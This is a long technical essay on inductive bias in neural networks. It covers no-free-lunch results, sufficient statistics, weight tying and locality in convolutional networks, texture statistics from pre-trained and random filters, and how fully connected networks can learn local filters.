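# Inductive bias in neural networks, and whether pre-training can replace hand-designed summary statistics

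## What inductive biases and summary statistics are

In machine learning, a *learner* is a program that takes a set of examples, the training data, and returns a general rule that also covers new cases. Its *inductive bias* is everything other than the training data that leads it to return one rule rather than another. A *summary statistic* is a number or short list of numbers computed from a dataset and used in its place, such as the average of a long column of measurements.

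Neural networks are functions with many adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit the examples. When there are few examples, many different functions can fit them, so the choice among them depends on further assumptions. For much of the field's history, people supplied these assumptions through the layout of the network or the statistics they fed to it. A newer approach, pre-training, first trains the network on a larger body of other data in the hope that the weights will encode useful assumptions. Researchers in several sciences are now testing how far this can replace *hand-designed* statistics, which people choose using their knowledge of the subject.

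### Why data alone never fix a generalisation

Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to every string of three binary digits. There are eight such strings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner that has seen the right answers for six of the strings can eliminate all but four rules. For each of the two unseen strings, two of the remaining rules give yes and two give no. To predict an answer, the learner has to rank rules that fit the data equally well, so the ranking has to come from something other than the data. In a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell concluded more generally that a learner with no bias cannot classify a case it has not already seen.

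In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved what people now call the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, each has the lower expected error on unseen cases in as many problems as the other. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right.

That average treats every possible labelling of the world as equally likely, which is unrealistic. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, point out that almost all of those labellings are patternless, in the precise sense that no computer program much shorter than the list of labels can print it. Real datasets, by contrast, compress well. The researchers reshaped tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, fed them to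 networks designed for vision, and could still prove that the networks would do better than chance on new cases. They conclude that one broad preference for simple rules works for many problems, and that people need not tailor a bias to each.

A broad preference helps a network learn, but *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a more specific one can help it considerably more. The researchers trained more than 6,000 small language models on seven datasets of English, program code and school mathematics. In each model, they replaced the fixed nonlinear functions inside the network with two adjustable curves of 64 numbers each. They tuned the curves on one dataset, froze them, and trained a fresh model around them. Curves tuned for the dataset at hand improved results on all seven, but curves tuned on mathematics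 did worse than the standard functions on English and code. When the researchers scrambled the order of the text before tuning, the resulting curves worked very poorly, so the 128 numbers must reflect something about sequence and not just word frequencies. The models were small, at 40 to 120 million weights, and the gains may shrink at scale.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object to the theorem's picture of learning, in which algorithms are purely data-driven and so each must carry an inherent bias that needs justification. They argue that many standard algorithms are better understood as dependent on a model. Someone who fits a straight line to data has already judged that a straight line is sensible, and that judgment doesn't count for or against the fitting method. This seems right, and it shifts attention from ranking algorithms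 to where the assumptions in each application come from.

An assumption can rule generalisations out or merely rank them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls these restriction biases and soft biases. The standard restriction is the convolutional network, whose designers force many connections to share one weight so that the network treats every part of an image alike. For a soft bias, take a polynomial with powers up to 15 and fit it by minimising

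data misfit + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of the j-th power. The penalty grows with the power, so the fit uses high powers only where the data demand them, and points on a straight line yield a straight line. In Wilson's tests on three problems this curve did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, whatever the amount of data.

### Summary statistics and sufficiency

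A summary throws information away. Whether the loss matters depends on what someone wants to know and on how they think the data arose. Write x for the data, θ for the unknown quantity of interest, and p(x|θ) for the probability of the data when θ has a given value. A statistic T(x) is *sufficient* for θ if it keeps all the information that the data hold about θ under the stated model. The test for this is the factorisation criterion: T is sufficient exactly when

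p(x|θ) = g(T(x), θ) · h(x)

for some non-negative functions g and h. The unknown θ appears only in g, and g depends on the data only through T(x). The factor h can depend on the data in any way at all, but it does not involve θ. Two datasets with the same value of T therefore lead to the same conclusions about θ, and nobody loses anything by discarding the rest.

For normally distributed measurements of known spread, the average is sufficient for the true mean, but the median is not. Under mild conditions, only a restricted class of models, the exponential families, has a sufficient statistic whose length stays bounded as the dataset grows. For images, texts or maps of galaxies, people mostly choose a summary that has worked well before and accept some loss of information. Often they cannot measure this loss because p(x|θ) has no formula they can evaluate. This is the case in simulation-based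 inference, which estimates a simulator's parameters from data whose probability nobody can compute directly.

### Ten coin flips

Take the flips HTHTHTHTHT and the task of giving the probability that the next flip is heads.

One learner keeps only the number of heads, 5 out of 10. This count is sufficient if the flips are independent and heads has the same unknown probability θ each time, because then p(x|θ) = θ⁵(1 − θ)⁵, which depends on the data only through the count (here h(x) = 1). If every value of θ was equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the *posterior*, the probability distribution over θ after seeing the data, has mean (5 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.5, so the learner predicts heads with probability 0.5.

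Another learner counts transitions, that is, which outcome followed which. The last flip was tails, and heads followed all four earlier tails. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding estimate as (c + 1)/(N + k), where N is the number of recorded transitions out of the current outcome, c is how many of them led to the outcome in question, and k is the number of possible outcomes. The estimated probability of heads is therefore (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 5/6.

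Both learners received the same ten flips and calculated correctly, so their answers of 0.5 and 5/6 differ only because they kept different information about the flips. The sequence HHHHHTTTTT also has five heads, so the head-counter again gives 0.5. The transition-counter now gives 1/6, because none of the four flips that followed a tail was a head. The gap is just as large, but in the opposite direction.

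Neither answer is best in general. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) gives the conditions under which transition counts with this kind of correction produce the best possible prediction. The source must be a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on a fixed number of the latest outcomes (here just one), and the probabilities for each context must be independent of those for the others. The "+1" corresponds to a uniform prior over these probabilities. If learning about one context is informative about another, the best prediction has no such simple formula.

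Choosing a summary statistic also implies an assumption about the source, so the choice is itself an inductive bias. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, considered someone who summarizes a sequence by its starting state and transition counts, and assigns equal probability to any two sequences that share them. They proved that, for processes that keep returning to their starting state, this person is treating the source as a Markov chain with unknown transition probabilities, even if the person does not know what a Markov chain is.

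The data can help choose between the two statistics, up to a point. With uniform priors and an even chance for the first flip, the sequence HTHTHTHTHT has probability 1/2772 under independent flips and 1/60 under a Markov chain, a ratio of about 46 to 1 in favor of the chain. But this comparison needs the transition counts, so someone who stored only "5 heads out of 10" cannot make it. It also covers only the two models that a person thought to include. A rule under which the coin alternates for ten flips and then lands tails forever fits the sequence perfectly, and only a prior judgement keeps it out of consideration.

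### Pre-training, fine-tuning and frozen encoders

*Pre-training* means training a network on one task or dataset before using it for another. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier task as usually a general one with plenty of data. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on the target task, which may have little data. Language models pre-train mainly by next-token prediction, in which the network learns to estimate the probability of the next item in a sequence from the items before it.

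Fine-tuning can change every weight. An option that needs less computation keeps the pre-trained weights fixed and trains only a small final stage, the readout, on the numbers the network computes internally. A network used this way is a *frozen encoder*, and those numbers are its features. They serve as summary statistics because they replace the raw data in every later step, though there are often many of them and nobody chose what each one should measure.

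A network's starting weights can hold an inductive bias. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, compared two networks with the same architecture and training procedure. One started from random weights and the other from weights prepared to encode a Bayesian prior. Both had to learn 56 artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow an abstract rule such as "one or more copies of AB". The network with random weights needed about ten times as many examples as a symbolic learner with the relevant assumptions built in, while the network with prepared weights came close to the symbolic learner. On 8.5 million words of real English, the prepared weights gave almost no advantage. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 19.67 with them and 19.75 without. They helped more when data were scarce.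 On one thirty-second of that text, a small network's perplexity was 51.2 with the prepared weights and 57.4 without.

This is limited evidence for pre-training, because McCoy and Griffiths prepared the weights by *meta-learning*, which adjusts a network's starting point so that it will later learn a new language well. They also tried ordinary pre-training, but it did not work well for their purpose. Pre-training optimises performance on the earlier task, and any bias it leaves for the later one is a by-product. It can also leave no such bias. Anguita and colleagues show that in a simplified network, for some scales of the initial weights, the solution that fine-tuning reaches does not depend on the pre-training task.

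### Three places for prior knowledge

Prior knowledge can enter a network through its architecture, through a statistic computed beforehand, or through pre-trained weights. An engineer who believes that each coin flip depends on the one before could build a network that predicts from transitions alone, or count the transitions and give the counts to a simple predictor. The engineer could also train a general-purpose network on thousands of sequences from different Markov chains and let it learn to count transitions itself. Edelman and colleagues took this third approach with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and the results came close to those of the best possible predictor. Nobody told the networks to count transitions, but the researchers chose Markov chains to train them on, so the assumption that each flip depends on the one before was built into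 the training data instead of a statistic.

The borders between the three places are not sharp, since the 128 numbers of Teney and colleagues came out of training and then became a fixed part of an architecture. But the places differ in how easily a person can inspect what is in them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) uses this difference to defend hand-designed assumptions. It argues that networks depend on prior assumptions just as much, but that a person can read, dispute and replace an explicit list of building blocks, whereas a network's assumptions are scattered over many design choices. That last claim is fair for pre-trained weights but too strong for convolutional networks, whose central constraint can be stated in one sentence.

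Whether pre-trained weights can replace a hand-designed statistic depends on the later task and the number n of labelled examples for it. Let E_stat(n) be the expected error on new cases of a good predictor that uses the statistic and those n examples, and let E_pre(n) be the same for a predictor that uses the pre-trained network, whether frozen or fine-tuned. Pre-training replaces the statistic for that task and n if E_pre(n) ≤ E_stat(n) and the data and computation required are acceptable.

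The definition includes the number of examples, n, because two methods that perform equally well with a million examples may do so only because neither bias matters any more. The resources each method uses are harder to measure. Pre-training can take a lot of computation, but many later tasks can reuse the result. Similarly, experts devise a good statistic once and others reuse it for decades. The strictest test is a *compute-matched comparison*, which gives both methods the same total computation but doesn't account for this reuse.

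Many experiments compare a pre-trained network with the same network started from random weights. This is an easier test than comparing it with a hand-designed summary statistic, but the pre-trained network can still do worse, which is called *negative transfer*. If it does better, pre-training helped, but the experimenters still have to compare the network with the statistic.

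## Weight tying in convolutional networks

Convolutional networks rely on the assumptions that nearby pixels in an image are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Each assumption removes an easily counted number of weights from a general-purpose layer.

### From a fully connected layer to a convolution

Take a grey image of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and a layer that turns it into another 32 × 32 grid of numbers. In a *fully connected* layer, every output is a weighted sum of every input,

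y(i) = Σⱼ W(i, j) x(j),

which takes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. (This leaves out the constant that most layers add to each output.) Nothing in the layer records which pixels are neighbours. Someone could renumber the pixels, reorder the weights to match, and have the same layer as before.

*Locality* cuts most of these connections. Each output keeps only the ones to the 3 × 3 block of pixels around its own position:

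y(i) = Σₐ w(i, a) x(i + a),

where a runs over the nine steps from a pixel to itself and its neighbours. That leaves 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 weights. Pixels on the border lack some neighbours, and designers usually fill the gaps with zeros, known as padding. The count includes the weights that fall on padding.

*Tying* then forces the nine weights to be the same at every position, so that w(i, a) becomes w(a):

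y(i) = Σₐ w(a) x(i + a).

Only 9 weights remain. Together they form a *filter*, and sliding the filter over the image in this way is a convolution.

| Layer from 32 × 32 to 32 × 32 | Weights |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,048,576 |
| Local, untied | 9,216 |
| Tied, but every output depends on the whole image | 1,024 |
| Local and tied | 9 |

The third row is there because locality and tying are separate assumptions, and a designer can make either one without the other.

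With tying, each image also provides more evidence about each weight. Training adjusts a weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error L changes with that weight. For a tied weight, the gradient is a sum over positions, Σᵢ (∂L/∂y(i)) · x(i + a), so a single image supplies 1,024 pieces of evidence about each of the nine weights, compared with one for an untied weight.

In practice, a layer has many filters, and each produces its own grid of outputs, called a feature map. Designers also stack layers. After two layers of 3 × 3 filters, each output depends on a 5 × 5 block of the original image, and after many layers, it depends on most of the image. So although each layer combines only nearby values, a deep network can still relate distant parts of an image.

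The formula for the tied layer also shows why it treats all positions alike. Shift the image by t, so that the pixel now at position i is the one that used to be at i − t. The new output at position i is

Σₐ w(a) x(i + a − t) = y(i − t),

which is the old output, shifted by t. This is equivariance to shifts. With untied weights, the output at i would be Σₐ w(i, a) x(i − t + a), while a shifted copy of the old output would need w(i − t, a) in place of w(i, a). The two agree for every image and every shift only if the weights do not depend on i. For a layer that takes weighted sums, then, equivariance to shifts and tying are the same condition.

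Applying a nonlinear function to each output separately does not disturb this property. Averaging over all M positions goes further and removes the shift altogether:

(1/M) Σᵢ y(i − t) = (1/M) Σᵢ y(i).

The average of a convolutional layer's outputs over all positions is *invariant*, meaning it is the same wherever the pattern sits in the image. This holds exactly if the image wraps around at its edges. With zero padding it fails near the border, and in a network that keeps only every second output it holds only for shifts by an even number of pixels.

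### Origins

Kunihiko Fukushima introduced the main ideas in 1980 with the neocognitron, a network for recognising characters. He modelled it on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's account of the visual cortex of cats. Layers of cells that detect one feature in many places alternate with layers that tolerate small shifts. All the cells that detect the same feature have the same pattern of incoming connections. The network learned without an error signal from its final answers. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation, which computes the gradient for every weight in a network, to train tied filters on handwritten digits from American postal codes. Their network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 independent parameters. Each unit still had its own additive constant, so the network could treat positions somewhat differently.

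### How many training examples it saves

Having fewer weights suggests that a network needs fewer examples, but does not prove it. As Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, a wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function as any convolutional one if training sets the unneeded weights to zero and gives the same value to those a convolution would share. Any proof that convolutional networks need fewer examples must therefore take into account how training works, which is hard to analyse for deep networks.

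Li and colleagues get around this with a symmetry. An image with d pixels can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, and rotating that space mixes the pixel values with one another rather than turning the picture. If all the training and test points are rotated in the same way, a fully connected network that starts from Gaussian random weights and learns by ordinary gradient descent will make the same predictions as before, apart from the randomness of the starting weights. This is because the rotated weights are as likely a starting point as the originals, and every training step preserves the rotation. The result holds for any depth and width. Such a network therefore learns a task no faster than it learns every rotated version of it, including versions in which the pixel grid has lost all meaning. Li and colleagues call the training algorithm equivariant for this reason. Unlike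 equivariance to shifts, which describes what a layer computes, this property describes how the network learns.

A toy task shows how weight tying can reduce the number of training examples needed. Each image has d pixels, and only one, in a random place, is non-zero. Its value is +1 or −1, and the label is that value. Because of the symmetry, an untied network's prediction for a test image can depend on that image only through its inner products with the training images. With fewer than d/2 training examples, there is at least an even chance that the test image's non-zero pixel was zero in all of them. Every inner product is then zero regardless of the label, so the network can do no better than chance on that image. Its overall error is therefore at least 1/4. A tied layer that sums all the pixels and multiplies the total by one weight needs to learn only the sign of that weight, which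 it can do from one example.

The gap in the number of examples needed is larger in the main theorem. The input is 2d independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the label indicates whether the sum of the squares of the first d numbers is greater than that of the last d. Any algorithm with the rotation symmetry needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d² to get below a certain fixed error. For a two-layer convolutional network, the number depends on the desired accuracy and confidence but not on d. The d² term arises because the rotated versions of this task include a family described by d × d rotation matrices, each with d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, and the algorithm must distinguish the members of that family.

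Li and colleagues labelled ordinary photographs by whether each one's first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than its second. On this task, convolutional networks with 10 filters per hidden layer consistently beat fully connected networks with thousands of hidden units.

The theorem is rigorous, but the task favors the convolutional network. A filter with a single weight, followed by squaring and summing over each half, already yields the two totals, so the network only has to learn how to compare them. The label also depends on which half is which, so position matters in this task.

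Another of their results is closer to real images and covers training methods such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight and so lacks the rotation symmetry. With suitable random starting weights, Adam is still unaffected by reordering the pixels in the same way in every image. The task is to tell whether two white pixels on a ring of d pixels, the rest black, are side by side or have one black pixel between them. Any algorithm unaffected by pixel order needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to 1/4. For a convolutional network, log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples are enough for perfect accuracy with probability 1 − δ. On a ring of 10,000 pixels, the first kind of algorithm needs at least 1,000 examples, while 12 are enough for the convolutional network to be perfectly accurate with 99.9% probability. The bound for the convolutional network assumes a training procedure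 that always finds a convolutional network that fits the examples, and the theorem does not show that Adam does this.

None of this separates the effect of tying from that of locality. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) do so in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, using a task that resembles finding a cat somewhere in a photograph. An image consists of k patches of d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains either an unknown pattern of length 1 or the negative of that pattern, and the label is the sign. Gaussian noise with variance σ² covers the whole image. Lahoti and colleagues compare three networks with one hidden layer of k units. In the fully connected network each unit receives the whole image, in the local one each unit receives its own patch, and in the convolutional one all units also share their weights. All three set weak responses to zero, which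 helps them to ignore patches with only noise. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of examples for reaching a small fixed error are:

| Network | At least | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | σ²k²d | |
| Local, untied | σ²kd | σ²k(k + d) |
| Local and tied | | σ²(k + d) |

In the proofs, the powers of k arise because a network without tied weights must in effect learn the pattern separately in each of the k positions, and only one image in k has the pattern in any given position. A fully connected network must find each of these patterns among all kd inputs, which takes about σ²kd relevant images, or σ²k²d in all. A local network has the patch boundaries built in and needs about σ²d relevant images per position, but it must still learn the same pattern k times. With tied weights, the network learns a single copy of the pattern from all the images. When patches are large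 compared with their number, locality and tying each reduce the number of images needed by a factor of roughly k. With 16 patches of 256 numbers, the bounds differ by a factor of about 15 at each step.

The upper bounds are proved for a training procedure with two gradient steps, so they show that training can find a good network, not just that one exists. After the first step, the weights match the pattern only weakly, but well enough for the threshold to remove the patches that contain only noise. The second step learns from the remaining patches. Lahoti and colleagues think the k in (k + d) may come from their analysis of gradient descent and not from the task itself.

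The results assume that σ is no larger than about 1/√k, that the fully connected and untied networks learn by an algorithm with the relevant symmetries, and that the pattern always fits exactly inside one patch. The last assumption favors the local networks, because a cat in a real image does not line up with a grid the designer chose in advance. Even so, this is the best available account of what tying contributes on its own. The factor of k is the number of places in which an untied network would have to learn the same thing separately.

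Both sets of theorems concern shallow networks. In an Alignment Forum round-up of papers, Quintin discusses a theoretical analysis of deep networks with infinitely wide layers. If such a network is fully connected, how easily it learns a function depends only on how many inputs interact in that function. If it is convolutional, how easily it learns the function also depends on how far apart those inputs are, so stacking local layers creates a graded preference for nearby interactions rather than just ruling out distant ones. The analysis is only a rough guide to real networks because it assumes idealised inputs and because these infinitely wide networks do not learn new features during training.

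### Averaged features as summary statistics

A tied filter followed by an average over positions turns an image of any size into one number, and many filters give a list of numbers, which is a summary statistic. The transition counts for ten coin flips are an example. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, a filter that subtracts each flip from the next, with negative results set to zero, outputs 1 wherever heads follows tails and 0 everywhere else. The sum of the outputs is the number of such transitions, which is 4 for HTHTHTHTHT, and doesn't record where they occur.

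Textures such as gravel, bark or woven cloth suit this kind of summary because one patch looks much like another. The vision scientist Béla Julesz proposed in 1962 that statistics of this sort determine how a texture looks to people. A demanding test of this idea is to compute the statistics of a photograph, then adjust the pixels of a random noise image until its statistics match. If the result looks like the same texture, the summary has kept what matters to human vision.

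Portilla and Simoncelli (1999), in *Texture Modeling and Synthesis using Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, designed such a summary by hand. They started from wavelets, fixed filters that respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation. Their statistics describe how each filter's output correlates with itself at nearby positions, how the strengths of the outputs correlate across orientations and scales, and how pixel values are distributed overall. In the full version, *A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* (2000), they generated textures by repeatedly adjusting a random image to match each group of statistics in turn. According to *A Generative Model of Natural Texture Surrogates* (2015), the summary uses 655 numbers to describe a 64 × 64 patch, which has 4,096 pixels.

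Fifteen years later, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the wavelets with a pre-trained network. They took VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and kept its weights fixed. In place of a carefully chosen set of statistics they used a single kind. For each pair of feature maps i and j in a layer, they multiplied the two maps position by position and added up the results:

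G(i, j) = Σₖ F(i, k) F(j, k),

where F(i, k) is the output of filter i at position k. The table of these sums is called a Gram matrix, and it records which features tend to occur together but not where. When Gatys and colleagues matched these matrices in the lower and middle layers, the generated textures were almost indistinguishable from natural originals, and clearly better than those from the hand-designed statistics. With only the lowest layer they got little more than structured noise. The method also failed on some very regular patterns, such as brick walls.

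On this evidence a frozen encoder had beaten an expert's summary, but the encoder's summary was much longer than the expert's 655 numbers. The full version had about 852,000 numbers, and a version with hardly any loss of quality had 177,000. Both are longer than a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has only 150,528. Compthe summary to about 10,000 numbers had little effect on quality, though, and even the plain averages of 1,024 feature maps, a summary less than twice as long as the expert's, gave what Gatys and colleagues call interesting textures.

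They also tried VGG-19 with random weights, got poor textures, and concluded that trained filters were crucial. A year later two of the three, Gatys and Bethge, co-wrote a study that found evidence against this. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) used a single convolutional layer with random, untrained filters. The best version had 1,024 filters in eight sizes, from 3 × 3 to 55 × 55 pixels. Its textures often rivalled those from the trained VGG-19 and sometimes looked better, particularly for regular patterns such as brick walls. The researchers also judged the random filters better than Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics, and at least as good as single-layer filters fitted to patches of natural photographs. The later version of the study, *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?* (2017), concludes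 that the task does not require many layers, pooling (merging neighbouring outputs) or training.

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suggest that the earlier failure may have been due to the settings of the software that adjusts the pixels. This software stops when progress becomes small, so they multiplied the error by ten million to keep it from stopping too early. They did not rerun the original 19-layer experiment, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

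Some of the random filters' success may also come from nearly copying the original image. A Gram matrix for 1,024 filters contains 524,800 different numbers, enough to determine a small image almost completely. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues acknowledge that their textures vary less from one another than those from VGG-19, and that deeper random networks sometimes reproduced the original exactly. But copying does not explain all of the success. The researchers also cut ten random patches from each of ten textures and measured the distances between the patches' Gram matrices. The random filters separated the textures about as well as VGG-19, while raw pixel values did not separate them at all.

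The methods using wavelets, trained filters and random filters all apply the same local filters everywhere and average over positions, usually after multiplying outputs together. Most of the success with textures therefore seems to come from this shared structure, and the choice of filters matters less than the 2015 results suggested. Someone comparing a pre-trained convolutional network with a hand-designed statistic can easily credit pre-training with what the architecture would have achieved by itself, so a network with random weights is the natural control.

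In object recognition, by contrast, the learned filters carry information about what the objects look like. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 87.7% of images, against 88.6% for the complete network. The network therefore needs little information about where in the image its high-level features occur. The experiment did not include a random-weight control, but the filters were trained on this same task, and nothing in the texture results suggests that random filters would do as well.

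Researchers later used the same statistics outside the study of vision. *Inferring low-dimensional microstructure representations using convolutional neural networks* (2016) measures the similarity of images of materials by the distance between their Gram matrices, and cosmologists compute related averages from maps of the sky. For images with more than three colour bands, *Multispectral Texture Synthesis using RGB Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) identifies the need to design and train a suitable network as the main obstacle, so it reuses networks trained on ordinary colour photographs. Random filters would also avoid that obstacle if the results for photographs also hold for these images.

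De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested how well these statistics match human categories in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*. They used 12 pre-trained networks to compute Gram matrices for 5,640 images, which people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped" and "woven". They then grouped the images into 47 clusters using only the Gram matrices. The best clusters gave about 2.7 bits of information about the human classes, compared with 5.5 bits for perfect agreement. Networks that better predict brain activity and human behaviour in object recognition did not produce clusters closer to the human classes, although with only 12 networks the study could have detected only a strong relationship.

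That result is a useful check on judging textures by eye, but it probably understates how much information the Gram matrices contain. The clustering algorithm used no labels and weighted every matrix entry equally, and a classifier trained on labelled examples might extract much more. De Paolis and colleagues also did not test random filters or Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics, so it is unclear whether either would have matched the human classes more closely.

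### When the assumption is wrong

Weight tying limits which functions a network can represent, rather than just favoring some of them, so more data may not help when the tying is wrong for the task. Suppose a network must tell whether a bright dot is in the left or right half of an image. If the network is exactly equivariant to translation and then averages over all positions, it gives the same output wherever the dot is, so it will be correct half the time, however many examples it has seen.

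Some real tasks are partly like this. In 2014 Facebook's face-recognition system DeepFace first rotated and scaled each face into a standard position, so that the eyes and mouth appeared in about the same place. Its designers then used local but untied filters in several layers, because they thought different regions of an aligned face need different features. This required many more weights, which they could train because they had millions of labelled photographs.

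In practice, convolutional networks often have some access to position. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box near the bottom left of one original image also appeared near the bottom left of the textures they generated from it, even though their statistics should discard position. They found feature maps in VGG-19 that were strongly active only along the image's edges, and suspected that zero padding was the cause. A filter that responds to the padding marks the border, and later layers can pass that information inwards. Many networks also end with a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each position. Designers who want the network to use position can supply each pixel's coordinates as extra inputs.

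Averaging over positions can also discard too much when a task depends on the relative positions of parts but not their absolute positions. For example, the appearance of a brick wall depends on how the brick edges and mortar are arranged, as well as how much of each there is. *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016) addresses this by multiplying feature maps with shifted copies of themselves before averaging, so the statistics also record which features occur a fixed distance apart. Portilla and Simoncelli's hand-designed summary already included correlations of this type over short distances.

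The most complete failure comes from scrambling the pixels of every image, in both training and testing, with the same random reordering. This loses no information, since anyone who knows the reordering can undo it. A fully connected network trained in the usual ways is unaffected because its learning doesn't depend on pixel order, the same property that made it inefficient in Li and colleagues' theorems. But a convolutional network ends up applying its filters to groups of unrelated pixels.

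In Li and colleagues' ring of pixels, the two white pixels start out adjacent or one step apart. Scrambling almost always moves them too far apart for a filter three pixels wide to cover both at once, and the two classes then look identical after averaging over positions. The convolutional network, which needed a dozen examples before scrambling, is now close to guessing, while the fully connected network learns exactly as slowly as before. Scrambling whole patches does much less harm. In Lahoti and colleagues' task, the convolutional network processes the patches separately and adds up the results, so their order doesn't matter.

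Deep networks with less restrictive final layers perform better under such a mismatch. Goldblum and colleagues' vision networks, for instance, did better than chance on tables reshaped into images, where a cell's neighbours are largely arbitrary. But beating chance is a modest result, and a designer who does not know which inputs belong together has little reason to fix the neighbourhoods in advance. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn from data how to relate them, which leaves more of that decision to training.

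## Learning an architecture's bias from data

A wide fully connected network can represent every convolution, so training could in principle produce local filters with shared weights. Ordinary training on photographs does not produce them, but a network gets closer if the training algorithm favours few connections or if the data have the right structure.

### Local filters in fully connected networks

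*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) tests which part of a convolution matters most, starting with a shallow network that has one convolutional layer with 9 × 9 filters and two fully connected layers after it. Neyshabur removed first weight tying (using the same filter at every position) and then locality (connecting each unit to only a small patch of the image), and trained each version for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The original network classified 87.05% of new images correctly, the untied one 85.86% and the fully connected one 78.63%. In a deeper network, with eight convolutional layers, the drops were larger. Removing tying lowered accuracy by nearly 4 points, and removing locality lowered it by a further 22 points or more.

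Tying may have mattered so little partly because Neyshabur trained on altered copies of the photographs, including shifted ones, which gave even an untied network examples of the same pattern in several places. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) suggests that correlation between values at different positions in an image may also reduce the benefit of tying. In its simplified model, the final error of a convolutional network grows with this correlation, but that of a local, untied network does not. When both train at the same small learning rate, the untied network ends up with the lower error. The same learning rate may not suit both networks, though, so this doesn't show that tying is harmful.

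Neyshabur then trained the fully connected version with an algorithm called β-LASSO, which changes each weight w in two stages:

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λ sign(w)), then w ← 0 if |w| < βλ,

where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. The term λ sign(w) pulls every weight towards zero, and the second stage deletes weights that have become small. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.63% to 85.19%, within two points of the convolutional version. The pull towards zero achieved 82.45% without the deletions. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the fully connected network stayed about three points behind, and on photographs of house numbers it came out slightly ahead.

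The surviving connections in the first layer formed small local clusters. Within each cluster they skipped many pixels, presumably because adjacent pixels carry almost the same information. The algorithm does not use information about which pixels are neighbours, although the shifted copies did bring in some knowledge of images. Neyshabur did not try to learn which weights to tie. A few non-zero weights can be listed briefly, but an arbitrary pattern of ties takes many bits to describe, so pushing weights towards equal values should help only if the pattern is simple.

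Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, obtained an approximate form of tying with ordinary training, but on artificial images. They drew smooth random noise z from a Gaussian distribution in which the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance between them. They then computed each pixel as

x = ψ(gz)/Z,

where ψ is an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends and Z keeps the variance at 1. A large gain g pushes most pixels towards one of two extremes, which gives the image sharp edges. The network had to tell apart two classes of image that differ in how far the correlations reach.

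A fully connected network with 100 hidden units got more than 98% of the answers right. In about half of the units, the large weights were all in one small region of the image. In the rest, the weights formed wave patterns across the whole image. In networks with more units, the regions together covered the whole image, and the weights had nearly the same shape in each one. That shape closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

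Ingrosso and Goldt repeated the experiment with Gaussian images that had the same covariance between pixels. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no local filters appeared. Both sets of images have the same statistics after a shift, so shift symmetry alone does not produce a convolution. The data must also contain structure that covariance doesn't capture, such as edges.

A model with one hidden unit shows why. Leaving out the averaging over classes, its weights w change during training according to

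dw/dt = a C w + b ΔT(w, w, w),

where a and b are coefficients, C is the covariance, and ΔT measures correlations among four pixels beyond what the covariance implies. For Gaussian data ΔT is zero. When C depends only on distance, the patterns it favours are waves that extend over the whole image, so the first term cannot produce a local filter. ΔT breaks down into localised bumps, and the second term pulls the weights towards one of them. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the second term, the local filters disappeared.

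Real photographs have a similar structure. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) reports that a method using only the covariance of 50,000 small photographs extracts periodic patterns, while one that also uses non-Gaussian structure finds local patterns as well. In the paper's main experiment, repeatedly training a fully connected network and deleting its smallest weights left local connections, even without an explicit penalty on the number of connections.

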